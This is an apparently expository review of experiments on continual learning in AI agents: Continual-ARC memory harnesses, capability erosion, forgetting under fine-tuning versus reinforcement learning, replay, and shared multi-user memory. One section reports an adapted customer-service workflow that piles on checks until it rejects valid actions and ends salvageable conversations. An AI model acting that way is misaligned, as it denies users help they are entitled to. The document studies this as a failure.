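An agent that maintains payment software will rarely see the same bug twice, but it will see similar ones, sometimes weeks apart with other work in between. To test whether the agent can apply what it learned earlier, a stream has to bring back each kind of task after a gap, as a new instance that a remembered answer won't solve. PATH-Bench repeats one unchanged probe task, and AgentStream never returns to an earlier benchmark. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) builds a stream in which every task comes back in a new form, and scores agents that write notes and agents that change their weights on the same scale.

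### Twenty-five puzzles and what they cost

The tasks come from ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another, for example by drawing diagonal lines from every coloured cell. A solver normally sees a few worked examples, called demonstrations, and must produce the output grid for a new input grid. Lenton and colleagues used software that generates new grids for a known rule, so they could present each of 25 puzzles eight times without repeating a grid.

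About four puzzles are active at any moment. Each appears in a short burst, disappears and returns later, while new puzzles keep arriving. The agent has met 14 of the 25 puzzles by the fiftieth instance and all of them by the hundredth. The median gap before a return is five instances and the longest is 141.

At the start of an instance, the agent sees one input grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, but no demonstrations. It may request up to eight demonstrations and submit up to eight answers. Each demonstration and each wrong answer uses one unit of a 16-unit budget, and failing to solve the instance counts as using all 16. An agent that remembers the rule can therefore answer at once without using any of the budget. Every instance opens a new conversation, so only what the harness saved carries over. The agent is told that puzzles recur with new inputs, and after each verdict it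 gets another turn in which it can save something.

### Two measures of what memory saves

The stateless baseline is the same agent with its state wiped before every instance, which Lenton and colleagues call the reset. Their measure for the stream itself is the share learned:

L = (reset spend − spend) / (reset spend − perfect-memory spend)

An agent with perfect memory would spend resources only on its first visit to each puzzle, so the denominator is the most that memory could save.

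For example, GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, used 57.2% of the budget at low reasoning effort when it kept nothing. Perfect memory would have reduced this to 6.4%. When a simple program stored the demonstrations and showed them again each time a task returned, the model used 47.7%, so L = (57.2 − 47.7) / (57.2 − 6.4) ≈ 0.19.

After the stream, the researchers freeze the agent's stored state and give two tests. One has 100 fresh instances of the 25 familiar puzzles, and the other has 100 puzzles that the agent never met in the stream. The score on each is the share saved:

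S = 1 − spend / reset spend

GLM-5.3 Flash, a mid-sized open model, used 4.6% of the budget on familiar puzzles in its best harness run, compared with 17.7% when wiped. That gives S = 1 − 4.6/17.7 = 0.74, which here means a saving of about two units per puzzle. As with normalised gain, S can be large even though the absolute saving is small when the wiped agent already does well.

### Notes, stored demonstrations and programs

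The table gives the share saved on familiar and unseen puzzles for three models, the smallest of which is Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. GPT-6 Luna runs at high reasoning effort. The harness is prime-agent, one of three publicly available harnesses in the study. The "program library" is a fixed procedure outside the harness that has the model write a program for each puzzle, checks the program against the demonstrations and runs it when the puzzle returns.

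| Method | Qwen, familiar | Qwen, unseen | GLM, familiar | GLM, unseen | Luna, familiar | Luna, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness as shipped | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| Harness, asked to save liberally | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.26 | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Harness, told to save one checked program per puzzle | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Replayed demonstrations, no harness | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.51 | −0.01 |
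| Program library, no harness | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.73 | −0.02 |
| Harness with trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The harness as shipped saved little or nothing. GLM's saving on familiar puzzles averaged 0.25 over three complete runs, which is somewhat better than the table shows but still about half of what GLM saved when a program just replayed its old demonstrations.

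The success of plain replay fits an earlier experiment on similar puzzles. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions and had it rewrite its lessons after each puzzle. Over ten runs on 33 puzzles, its single-attempt accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten passes. On 19 puzzles that it had solved every time without memory, accuracy fell to about 53%, but the researchers had picked those puzzles for their perfect scores, so the ten-run figure is more reliable. In household, shopping and app tasks, agents that kept raw records of past attempts did about as well as those that kept rewritten lessons. Replaying a stored demonstration avoids losing detail in a rewrite, but the model has to work out the rule again each time the task returns.

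Telling the harness exactly what to save made the largest difference. The instructions were to write a program for the puzzle, check it against every demonstration, save it in a named folder and look there first when the puzzle returned. With GPT-6 Luna at high effort, the three harnesses then saved between 0.62 and 0.72. At low effort they saved only 0.28 to 0.35, so the procedure depends on a model that can write working programs. Qwen gained nothing from the instructions, although it saved 0.65 when the program library filed its programs for it.

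People who knew how the test worked wrote this guidance, so the results with it show what the harnesses can do rather than what they do by default. An operator could write something similar for a known job, such as "save a tested script for each type of refund", but only after noticing that the job recurs.

### Where the lessons got lost

Lenton and colleagues read the stored files to find out why the default settings failed. With GLM, prime-agent saved 106 notes, including a rule in words for each of the 25 puzzles. But the harness listed at most six notes at the start of an instance, and it chose them before the puzzle appeared. The agent returned 154 times to a puzzle it had a note on, but the list included that note in only 40 of those cases.

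On those 40 returns, the agent solved every puzzle and used 10.6% of the budget. On the other 114, it used 23.7%, almost the same as the 24.7% it used on returns with its memory wiped. The notes weren't assigned to returns at random, so the 40 may have included easier puzzles. Still, the large difference suggests that retrieval was the main problem, since the notes were in the store and seemed to help whenever the model received them.

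With GPT-6 Luna, the same harness failed at an earlier step. The harness deletes every entry an agent saves during a session unless the agent marks it as global, and the agent never marked one in 600 sessions. Some of prime-agent's built-in storage tools also failed to load because of how the researchers had installed it. The researchers repeated several hundred instances with the tools working and found no difference beyond chance.

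The second harness, hermes-agent, loaded a saved skill on nearly all of the 175 returns at every effort level, but most of these skills held general advice on how to approach a puzzle. The advice also seems to have displaced useful work. At low effort, the agent ran code 2.7 times per instance with its memory and 15.4 times without it.

At low effort, Hermes-agent wrote some files about particular puzzles and retrieved them on 46 occasions when a puzzle returned. It solved 52% of those instances, compared with 81% of the rest. The files may not have caused the lower score, because the harness reviews the agent's work only after a turn with at least ten tool steps, so the files were probably about the hardest puzzles. Comparing the same puzzles with and without their files would show whether the files do harm.

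The third harness, openclaw, has a file that every session reads, but it copies a memory there only after the agent has searched for that memory several times. The agent hardly ever searched, so no memory qualified. The researchers had also left the search function unconfigured in these runs. They turned it on for the runs in which they asked the harness to save liberally, and openclaw then wrote between 47 and 84 notes per run. It opened a note about the current puzzle on one of the 329 returns in its logs.

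These failures match the gates described at the start of this reference. Prime-agent with Luna failed to preserve the lesson, while openclaw and prime-agent with GLM preserved lessons that didn't reach the model. Hermes-agent delivered its notes reliably, but most of them contained nothing that could answer the puzzle. All of these failures produced nearly the same score.

### Unseen puzzles and trained weights

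Notes on familiar puzzles hardly helped with new ones, even though the rules share simple operations such as filling cells and moving objects. The clearest exception was GLM with the harness as shipped, which saved 0.08 on unseen puzzles after Lenton and colleagues had repeated the test many times. Some notes did harm, an effect called negative transfer. At low effort, hermes-agent with Luna, asked to save notes liberally, spent 25% more on unseen puzzles than it did with its memory wiped.

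Training the weights worked better. The method, DAgger, uses a stronger model as a teacher, here GLM teaching Qwen:

- The student plays a puzzle through the harness.
- For each point the student reached, the teacher writes the reply it would have given, including its reasoning.
- Training adjusts an adapter attached to the student to make those replies more likely.
- The student plays later puzzles with the new adapter, and the teacher corrects it again.

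The teacher therefore corrects the student in the situations it gets into, including those caused by its own mistakes. After the stream, the trained student saved 0.57 on familiar puzzles and 0.29 on unseen ones. It solved 47 to 52 of the 100 unseen puzzles, compared with 13 to 26 before training.

Part of this gain came from better habits that have little to do with puzzles, such as writing replies the test software can read. Before training, about two thirds of Qwen's test instances ended in an unreadable reply, and training reduced this to 42% on unseen puzzles. Lenton and colleagues also gave the untrained student the page of playing rules that its teacher had used. It then solved 22 to 33 unseen puzzles, well below the trained student's total.

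To check whether Qwen had simply failed to find its notes, the researchers put all 71 of the teacher's files into every prompt. The student then saved 0.64 on familiar puzzles, about as much as with trained weights, but only 0.02 on unseen ones. The teacher also wrote a letter explaining whatever it thought would help with future puzzles, but this didn't help on unseen ones either.

This is good evidence that the stored files could not replace training, but the files and the training data did not contain the same information. The files had about 89,000 tokens and mostly recorded solutions to particular puzzles. The training data had 21.3 million tokens and showed the teacher's reasoning at about 21,000 separate points. Training also took 263 hours of GPU time and cost about $1,250, including the teacher's replies, for one small model and one user. This kind of training needs a stronger model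 whose reasoning the developer can read. Lenton and colleagues tried two other training methods, one without a teacher, and could not get either to work reliably.

Weight updates can damage old skills, but the experiment showed no measurable forgetting. Each training phase drew on every earlier game, which probably protected what the student had learned.

The results for stronger models are less informative about unseen puzzles, because these models had less room to improve. GLM already solved more than 90% of them with its memory wiped. Better notes could hardly have lowered its score much, since most of what remained came from demonstrations, and an agent usually needs at least one to discover a new rule. Even when the researchers gave GLM 131 ready-made functions from which the stream's rules were built, it used them in fewer than a tenth of the instances, and its score did not fall.

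Notes have helped with new puzzles in a different set-up. *ARCMEMO* (Ho, Si and colleagues, 2025) stored small, general concepts instead of whole solutions, and raised a model's score on ARC-AGI-1 from 55.17 to 59.33. Seeing demonstrations did not lower the score, which measured only whether the model found the rule. However, some of the improvement came from second passes over the same puzzles, which were no longer entirely new.

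### Wiped agent or bare model

Qwen with a wiped memory solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles in the prime-agent harness. The bare model, given only the puzzle, solved 31, so the harness made this small model worse. An agent that learned only to cope with its harness would therefore outscore its wiped version.

This affects the main result for trained weights. On unseen puzzles, the trained student used 60.4% of the budget, the wiped agent 84.7% and the bare model about 73%. The saving is 0.29 relative to the wiped agent but only about 0.17 relative to the bare model. Training still helped, but someone choosing between the trained agent and the bare model should expect the smaller saving.

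Comparing an agent with the bare model can also err in the other direction, by overstating the gain from memory. Lenton and colleagues also ran Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games. With its memory on, the agent solved 65.8% of the levels in the stream, while the bare model solved 25.8%, which would suggest that memory added 40 points. But the wiped agent also solved 65.8%, so the whole improvement came from the harness's tools and way of playing. PATH-Bench used the bare model as its stateless baseline, so its reported gains and losses may include effects of the harness.

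Comparing the agent with its wiped version isolates the effect of what it stored, and comparing it with the bare model shows whether the complete system is worth using. A developer could inflate the first difference by building an agent that plays badly when its memory is empty, so Lenton and colleagues flag any result in which the wiped agent does worse than the bare model.

Comparing an agent's early visits with its later ones can't replace either baseline. At medium effort, GPT-6 Luna without memory used 16 percentage points more of the budget on returns than on first visits. It couldn't have learned or forgotten anything, so the returning instances must have been harder for it.

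### How far the puzzles resemble work

The identity code makes the agent's job easier than it would be in a company. A bug report doesn't come with a label linking it to the earlier bug it resembles, and recognising the likeness may be the hardest part. Lenton and colleagues included the code because the same input grid can belong to two puzzles with different rules, and because they wanted to measure memory separately from recognition. The agents also got an immediate and correct verdict on every answer, unlike those in AgentStream.

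Most of the runs used small or inexpensive models on the easiest set of puzzles. A smaller experiment with Kimi on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles showed the same pattern. The harness as shipped produced no measurable savings, guidance to keep programs produced savings of 0.66 on familiar puzzles, and nothing helped on unseen ones. Stronger models might keep a program for each puzzle without being told to, but nobody has yet tested them on the full set of methods.

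The schedule seems to matter less than it did in AgentStream. Lenton and colleagues repeated the GLM experiment in eight other uncapped runs, with schedules ranging from one puzzle at a time to fully shuffled. On familiar puzzles, the program methods always saved the most, followed by replayed demonstrations and then the harness as shipped. But the puzzles don't contradict one another, and the agent can tell from the code which note applies, so its notes have little chance of misleading it even in a mixed stream.

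### Several users sharing one stored state

Lenton and colleagues also ran streams in which two or four users, each with 25 puzzles of their own, shared one learner. The trained student's saving on unseen puzzles rose from 0.29 with one user to 0.40 with two, and was 0.39 with four. It levelled off at least partly because the training procedure stopped too early as the data grew. When they trained a new student on all four users' games at once, it saved 0.46.

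Adding users didn't help replayed demonstrations or saved programs, as expected, because one user's puzzles don't help solve another's. The users also never wanted different things. In a company, two people can mean different things by the same words, and a shared memory can then apply one person's meaning to the other's request.

In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o. In their example, one user asks a hospital database agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores the exchange. Another user then asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets 2 instead of the correct answer, 0. Across two hospital databases and a workplace chat system, such harmless conventions changed 57% to 71% of other users' results.

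The researchers designed the conventions to cause errors and paired them with related questions, so these rates don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. Filtering out personal conventions before saving reduced the rate from 57% to 6% in the chat system, but only from 71% to 33% in one of the databases. The database agent also stores program code, which can still contain a convention after the filter has removed it from the text.

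A more selective approach is to share procedures but keep each user's preferences separate. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, compared this with keeping all memory local to each user. Sharing procedures raised average scores for all four models they tested, by 2.4 to 4.1 points on web navigation, 1.3 to 2.5 on personal services and 0.2 to 2.9 on coding. Agents did worse on services and coding when they could also retrieve other users' preferences, labelled as belonging to someone else, than with shared procedures alone. Gemma scored 50.1 on coding with everyone's preferences, 56.2 with local memory and 57.6 with shared procedures alone.

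*Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) sorted lessons more finely, in a system with five users and seven agents that worked on coding, spreadsheet and terminal tasks. Each lesson went to one user with one agent, to one user with any agent, to one agent with any user, or to everyone. Compared with no memory, this sorting raised the pass rate by up to 16 points, while a single store for everyone raised it by 11.5.

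Many of those tasks came back unchanged, so a stored answer could be reused. On tasks that nobody had attempted before, the sorted memory gained 10.1 points and the single store 5.5. These gains are much larger than those from notes on unseen grid puzzles. Work tasks from the same benchmark may share tools, file formats and common mistakes, which a note can describe directly, whereas the puzzles share only abstract operations.

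The sorted memory also kept up to 90% of users' stated preferences about documents, such as file names and date formats. The single store kept 11%, no more than an agent without memory. With the best-performing version, though, one user's preference appeared in another user's memory in 3.6% of checks. Planted private facts, such as personal details in a loan form, appeared where they shouldn't in at most 0.02% of checks.

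## Testing old skills after new ones are learned: experiments on capability erosion

*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to a whole kind of work, such as routine refunds, after an agent adapts to another kind. Earlier experiments don't show this, because PATH-Bench retested one task at a time and the puzzles in Continual-ARC never contradicted one another. The paper covers four kinds of stored state: workflows, skill libraries, model weights and memories. It defines capability erosion as a rise in an agent's average error on earlier kinds of tasks when it adapts to a new kind.

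Each experiment by Yu and colleagues compares two agents that adapt to the same new tasks. One changes its stored state freely. The other uses the proposed remedy, capability-preserving evolution, which discourages changes to whatever the earlier tasks relied on. Showing erosion by this definition also requires the agent's score before it adapted, which they give as a number only for memory.

### Repairs that made easy cases harder

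The workflow experiment used EvoAgentX, software that rewrites an agent's sequence of model calls, checks and prompts. The tasks were airline, retail and telecom cases from Tau2, the customer service benchmark that also appeared in AgentStream. A language model sorted them into simple and complex. Yu and colleagues built a starting workflow on the simple cases and let both agents adapt it to about a fifth of the complex ones, in at most three rounds. They then tested the adapted workflows on all the simple cases and the remaining complex ones.

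After each round, an optimiser model reads the records of failed attempts and rewrites the workflow, often adding a check. The check makes sense in a long case, where one malformed intermediate result can ruin everything that follows. But it stays in the workflow for every later case, and further failures bring further checks. Eventually the workflow rejects valid but slightly unusual actions, and either falls back on a cautious reply or ends a conversation it could have saved. In the payment company, for example, a simple refund might fail because the customer typed a space in the order number. The preserving version gives the optimiser a description of the starting workflow's goals, output rules and ways of avoiding failure, to discourage it from rewriting them.

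The counts in this table follow from the published percentages.

| Cases solved after adaptation | GPT-5.1, free | GPT-5.1, preserving | GPT-5 nano, free | GPT-5 nano, preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple airline (14 cases) | 8 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Simple retail (30 cases) | 13 | 17 | 15 | 15 |
| Simple telecom (24 cases) | 6 | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| Average success rate, simple | 41.8% | 52.8% | 46.8% | 55.7% |
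| Average success rate, complex | 23.9% | 33.4% | 22.8% | 26.7% |

Yu and colleagues' main result is that the remedy improves simple-task performance "from 41.8% to 52.8%". Both scores were measured after adaptation, the first with the comparison method and the second with the remedy. Neither the text nor the tables give the starting workflow's score. If it solved 60% of the simple cases, both agents got worse, and if it solved 45%, one got worse and the other improved.

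The gap is also only 8 cases out of 68, or about 12 percentage points. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error would be 8.5 points, so chance could explain the gap. Some evidence does favour the preserving agent, which did at least as well in all six comparisons on simple cases.

With GPT-5.1, the freely adapting agent also did worse than the preserving agent on the complex cases, mainly in retail, where it solved 20.3% compared with 45.3%. If it had traded old skills for new ones, it should have been better at the new ones. A simpler explanation is that repairs based on about 15 retail cases made the workflow worse in general.

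### Skill libraries, weights and memories

In the skill experiment, agents learned algebra, then geometry, then number theory, from 500 problems each. The library held at most 30 skills. One geometry skill was to divide a polygon into triangles and add up their areas. The agent retrieved the five most relevant skills for each problem, and a designer model wrote new skills after failures. Once the library was full, the system deleted the least used skill whenever a new one was added. The agent rarely needs the polygon skill during number theory, so newer skills overtake it in use and the system eventually deletes it. The preserving version merges similar skills to free up space and protects those that have often been useful.

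The weight experiment used self-training on medical exam questions, first in anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry. The model wrote an explanation and an answer to each question, then trained an adapter on the attempts that reached the right answer. The next table gives the scores for both experiments after the third subject, with the free version listed before the preserving version.

| Stored state and model | First subject | Second subject | Third subject |
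|---|---|---|---|
| Skills, GPT-5 nano | 84.3 / 85.9 | 58.9 / 59.3 | 85.4 / 87.8 |
| Skills, GPT-4o mini | 82.6 / 84.4 | 50.8 / 51.1 | 73.5 / 76.1 |
| Weights, Qwen3-0.6B | 29.4 / 30.5 | 37.2 / 38.4 | 32.2 / 33.0 |
| Weights, Llama 3.2-3B | 68.9 / 70.3 | 79.4 / 79.5 | 53.0 / 53.5 |

Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with geometry skills that number theory skills displaced from the library. The remedy, merging skills, raised geometry scores by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. It helped most with number theory, which no later subject could have overwritten because it came last. Merging may therefore improve the library in general, which is useful, but these results are little evidence that it reduces forgetting.

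The differences for weights are also small. Qwen3-0.6B had little anatomy to forget in any case, because guessing among four options would score 25%.

Memory provides the best evidence of erosion. The agent kept a sheet of strategy notes from 30 problems in each of three subjects (counting and probability, prealgebra, and number theory), then updated it while working on geometry. Averaged over two models and the three earlier subjects, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.6%, but only to 83.3% when the system protected notes that had repeatedly proved useful. With 200 test problems per subject and model, the fall is about 28 answers out of 1,200, of which protecting the notes saved 20. The fall is far smaller than those under harmful histories in PATH-Bench. Yu and colleagues give no score for the models without notes, so it isn't clear how much the notes had helped in the first place.

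### Why equally large changes do unequal damage

Yu and colleagues explain erosion with an argument about curvature. Suppose an agent's settings are numbers, and its error on old tasks, the old-task loss, is at a minimum. Training then moves the settings a small step η in the direction that most reduces the new-task loss. If g is the slope (gradient) of the new-task loss, the old-task loss rises by about:

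(η² / 2) × gᵀHg

The matrix H describes how sharply the old-task loss curves upwards in each direction. For example, if a model has two settings and H = diag(10, 0.1), the old tasks are a hundred times more sensitive to the first setting than to the second. With η = 0.1 and g = (1, 1), the old-task loss rises by 0.005 × (10 + 0.1) = 0.0505. An equally long update along the second axis, with g = (0, √2), raises it by only 0.005 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.001. The amount of forgetting therefore depends on which settings change as well as on how much they change.

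The damage to the old task also grows with the square of the distance. Ten steps in the first direction would cause damage of about 5.05, a hundred times as much as one step, if the slope stayed the same. Progress on the new task at first grows only in proportion to the distance, so early steps do less damage for each unit of progress than later ones.

The remedy adds a penalty to the new-task loss. For weights, the penalty is:

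(λ / 2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, Fᵢ is an estimate of its importance to earlier tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method is called elastic weight consolidation and is well established for neural networks. In the example, suppose the new task's loss is lowest when both settings move by 1, and has a curvature of 1 in each direction. That move would raise the loss on the old tasks by 5.05. With λ = 1 and F = (10, 0.1), the moves shrink to 0.09 and 0.91. The loss on the old tasks then rises by only 0.08, and the agent still gets 58% of the improvement on the new task that the full move would give.

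This mathematics applies to smooth parameters such as weights. It is only an analogy for a library of text, because deleting a skill is a discrete change with no slope or curvature. Yu and colleagues therefore protect text by other means, such as merging skills. The argument also assumes that the agent starts at its best on the old tasks, which rules out new experience improving an old skill.

### Measuring the same skills before and after

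Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report starting scores in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* They ran Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash through four streams of tasks, each divided into blocks of 50 tasks of one kind. At the start and after each block, they froze the agent and tested it on fresh instances of every kind of task in the stream, with eight attempts at each. The results form a performance matrix, in which the starting scores are the row for the stateless baseline, the same agent with its original harness and an empty store.

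The experiments compared three methods. ReasoningBank retrieved the single most similar memory for each task. GEPA rewrote one strategy section in the agent's prompt. Meta-Harness could edit the prompt, memory files, skills and the harness's code, but kept an edit only if it improved results on the current kind of task. The table gives averages over the four streams, in points.

| Method | Gain just after learning | Interference and forgetting | Gain at the end |
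|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.5 |
| GEPA | +6.2 | −4.3 | +3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | +2.2 | −2.1 | +1.4 |

The middle column is the sum of negative transfer to types of task the agent hasn't reached yet and forgetting of those it has moved on from.

The clearest forgetting occurred in a stream of requests to call software functions. In the first block, requests lacked necessary details, and the agent had to ask for them. In the second, every request was complete, and unnecessary questions lowered the score. Before training, the agent asked for missing details in about 4% to 6% of incomplete requests. After the first block, GEPA had raised this rate to 29.8%, and accuracy on these requests was 15.5 points above the baseline. After the second block, the rate had fallen to 11.2% and the accuracy gain to 2.5 points. GEPA had replaced "ask first" with "act at once", but the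 agent needed a rule for telling incomplete requests from complete ones.

ReasoningBank deleted no memories, yet its gain on the same incomplete requests fell from 12.5 points to 4.5. The complete and incomplete requests used the same functions and nearly the same wording. By the end, ReasoningBank retrieved a memory from the complete requests for 52% of the incomplete ones. A stricter similarity threshold would not help, because the closest memory from the complete requests was as similar as the closest from the incomplete ones.

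Forgetting also depended on how GEPA happened to edit its prompt. In one stream, when function-calling tasks arrived, it condensed seven sections of database advice (3,386 characters) into one section of 1,034 characters. A 4-point gain on one of the databases later disappeared. In another stream, GEPA kept its six sections on science experiments unchanged, added new sections below them, and showed no forgetting.

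Mixing the tasks did not solve the problem. In a shuffled version of the four-block stream, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, while ReasoningBank's fell only from 2.8 to 2.3. This fits the AgentStream result, in which mixed tasks hurt a growing playbook most. But Meta-Harness's gain rose from 0.8 to 1.9, even though it also writes to a shared prompt.

Chen and colleagues conclude that current methods trade stability for plasticity. Part of this trade-off comes from how the two are measured. The score at the end of a block counts towards plasticity, and forgetting is the fall from that score, so one lucky result raises both. The formulas also ignore rises, which makes noise look like forgetting, as in PATH-Bench. The falls of 8 to 13 points on incomplete requests are too large to dismiss as effects of the measures, although each seems to come from a single run of the learning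 process. GEPA forgot the most but still finished with the highest average gain, so a more stable agent is not necessarily better.

### Checking old examples before accepting a change

Meta-Harness tests its edits only on current tasks. The test still limited forgetting, but mainly because it rejected at least half of the edits in some streams. When Chen and colleagues removed the test, the harm to other tasks grew from 0.3 points to 3.1 in one stream and from 0.5 to 5.5 in another.

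In *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test each prompt revision on old tasks as well as the current one. Their system first checks whether the revised prompt does better on the current task. It then runs the prompt on a small store of earlier examples and rejects the revision if the score on those examples falls by more than a set proportion. After a rejection, the system tries to fit the new lesson into another of its prompts. If the lesson fits in none of them, the system writes a new prompt. A selector chooses which prompt to use for each task.

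The test ran the small open model Qwen3-8B on tool use, then financial questions, then biology. After biology, the score on financial questions fell by 1.56 points, while with GEPA's single prompt it fell by 25.10. The rule can also be too strict. When the system accepted no drop on the stored examples, the gain from learning financial questions shrank from 44.58 points to 31.57. With so few examples, one unlucky answer may block a useful revision.

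### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

In Liu and colleagues' stream, a model trained with reinforcement learning lost an average of 8.32 points on its two earlier tasks. Several other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning still causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce demonstrations that usually come from another source, while reinforcement learning makes the model's own successful answers more likely.

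*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised training, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. It tests dozens of settings for each method and compares the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on general benchmarks. At the same new-task score, reinforcement learning left general benchmark results almost unchanged, while supervised training lowered them substantially.

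Their explanation is that a task often has many good answers, and reinforcement learning favours those the model already tends to give. Suppose a model gives the correct answer A 60% of the time, the equally correct answer B 20% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Rewarding correct answers can lead it to give A 75% of the time and B 25%. Training it on demonstrations that only use B would push it to 100% B. Both resulting models are always right, but the second has changed far more. The KL divergence from the new model to the old, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is 0.22 for the first change and 1.61 for the second.

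Across many training runs, the KL divergence on the new task, measured in the other direction, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in language models. In the image network, changes in the weights, adjusted for their importance to old tasks, explained only 58%. The penalty in Yu and colleagues' weight experiment limits these changes. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's own answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of training answers seems to matter more than the algorithm.

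*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in both Llama and Qwen models, and also attributes it to training on the model's own answers. The source of the demonstrations also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. In a simple mathematical model from *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), even correct demonstrations can do harm because training also copies their style, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers. KL divergence may not be the whole explanation, since *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that it did not fully predict forgetting. The same paper reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits but learned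 the new task more slowly.

### How much the training settings matter

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the forgetting blamed on supervised training comes from poorly chosen settings. The most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. In a tool-use experiment, a lower learning rate and smaller batches of examples lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on older abilities. They also repeated the strongest case of forgetting from *Retaining by Doing* and found that, with suitable settings, supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere.

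Developers usually choose the settings with the best new-task score. In chemistry, compared with settings chosen for both new and old tasks, this raised the new-task score by 2.2 points and lowered old-task scores by a further 7.1 points. We would expect something similar from the curvature argument, since the last gains on the new task cause the largest losses on old ones.

After careful tuning, training on the model's own answers still had an advantage on one of three tasks. Joshi, Srebro and Malach compared ordinary supervised training with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that can see the demonstration guides the model's own attempts. The two methods did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On bar exam questions, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 elsewhere, while supervised training gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Joshi and colleagues' main comparison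 leaves out reinforcement learning, and Shenfeld and colleagues had already compared the best results from many settings, so poor tuning may not explain the whole difference.

The damage was mostly to tasks that require a written answer, such as programming, mathematics and following instructions. Scores on multiple-choice tests hardly changed, so a check based only on those would have missed it. Joshi, Srebro and Malach also looked for warning signs during training, such as how far the weights had moved, but could not tell harmful settings from harmless ones without testing old abilities. Testing fewer abilities may be enough, since three of the nine, selected using the chemistry task, led to the same settings as all nine on the other two tasks.

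### Replaying old examples

A low learning rate requires more training steps. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replay, which mixes in data from the model's original training, greatly reduces forgetting even at a high learning rate. The trained puzzle learner in Continual-ARC also used a form of replay. If the original data is unavailable, a language model can generate approximate replay data itself.

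Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, compared replay with several ways of restricting weight changes. They trained an adapter on a Mistral model to classify news, then to judge the sentiment of film reviews, then to extract information from text. Two of the methods, CLoRA and OPLoRA, confine updates to directions that should not alter existing knowledge. Each cell shows accuracy on a task just after the model learned it and at the end of the sequence.

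| Method | News | Sentiment | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.0% → 55.5% | 95.3% → 78.1% | −21.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.0% → 53.9% | 93.8% → 78.1% | −21.9 |
| CLoRA | 82.8% → 50.0% | 93.8% → 91.4% | −17.6 |
| OPLoRA | 85.9% → 74.2% | 93.0% → 70.3% | −17.2 |
| 10% replay | 82.0% → 81.3% | 93.8% → 92.2% | −1.2 |

Elastic weight consolidation, the penalty that Yu and colleagues applied to weights, made no difference on average. The experiment used two random seeds and one version of each method, so it doesn't prove that such penalties never work, but replay's advantage is very large. CLoRA and OPLoRA had similar averages but protected different tasks.

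A stricter approach uses the slope of the old-task loss to block any step that would raise it. Ma and colleagues show geometrically how this can fail. Suppose the old-task loss is half the squared distance from an ideal point, and the system recalculates the slope only every ten steps. Each step moves the model at right angles to the stored slope by a tenth of its starting distance from that point, so every step looks harmless. After ten steps, the model has moved sideways by the full starting distance. By Pythagoras, its squared distance from the ideal point has doubled, and so has the loss.

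The same thing happened in an experiment that taught models to answer with codes. All 8,192 updates satisfied such a rule, yet the Mistral model kept only about 4% of its old answers. Applying the rule earlier, before the training software adjusted each update's size and direction, preserved 98% of one set of old answers but only 55% on average of two others.

Replay also has uneven effects. When Mistral learned only information extraction, replay raised retention on one set of old answers from 73% to 95%, but lowered exact matches on two other sets from 98% to 75%. Nearly all the answers in one of those two sets still had the right content in a different form, but in the other set some of the content was also wrong.

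## How a lesson from one task misleads on another: studies of what agents write down

Replay preserves old skills because the stored examples are correct, but the lessons an agent writes for itself may be wrong, or right only for the task they came from. Several studies from 2026 therefore examine the lessons as well as the agents' scores. The most detailed, *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), traced lessons back to the failed attempts that produced them.

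### Learning only from failures

For each model, Zhao and colleagues collected tasks that the model had failed on all three attempts. An agent then worked through these tasks, starting with an empty store and updating it only after failures. The agent never saw a verdict, a score or a correct answer.

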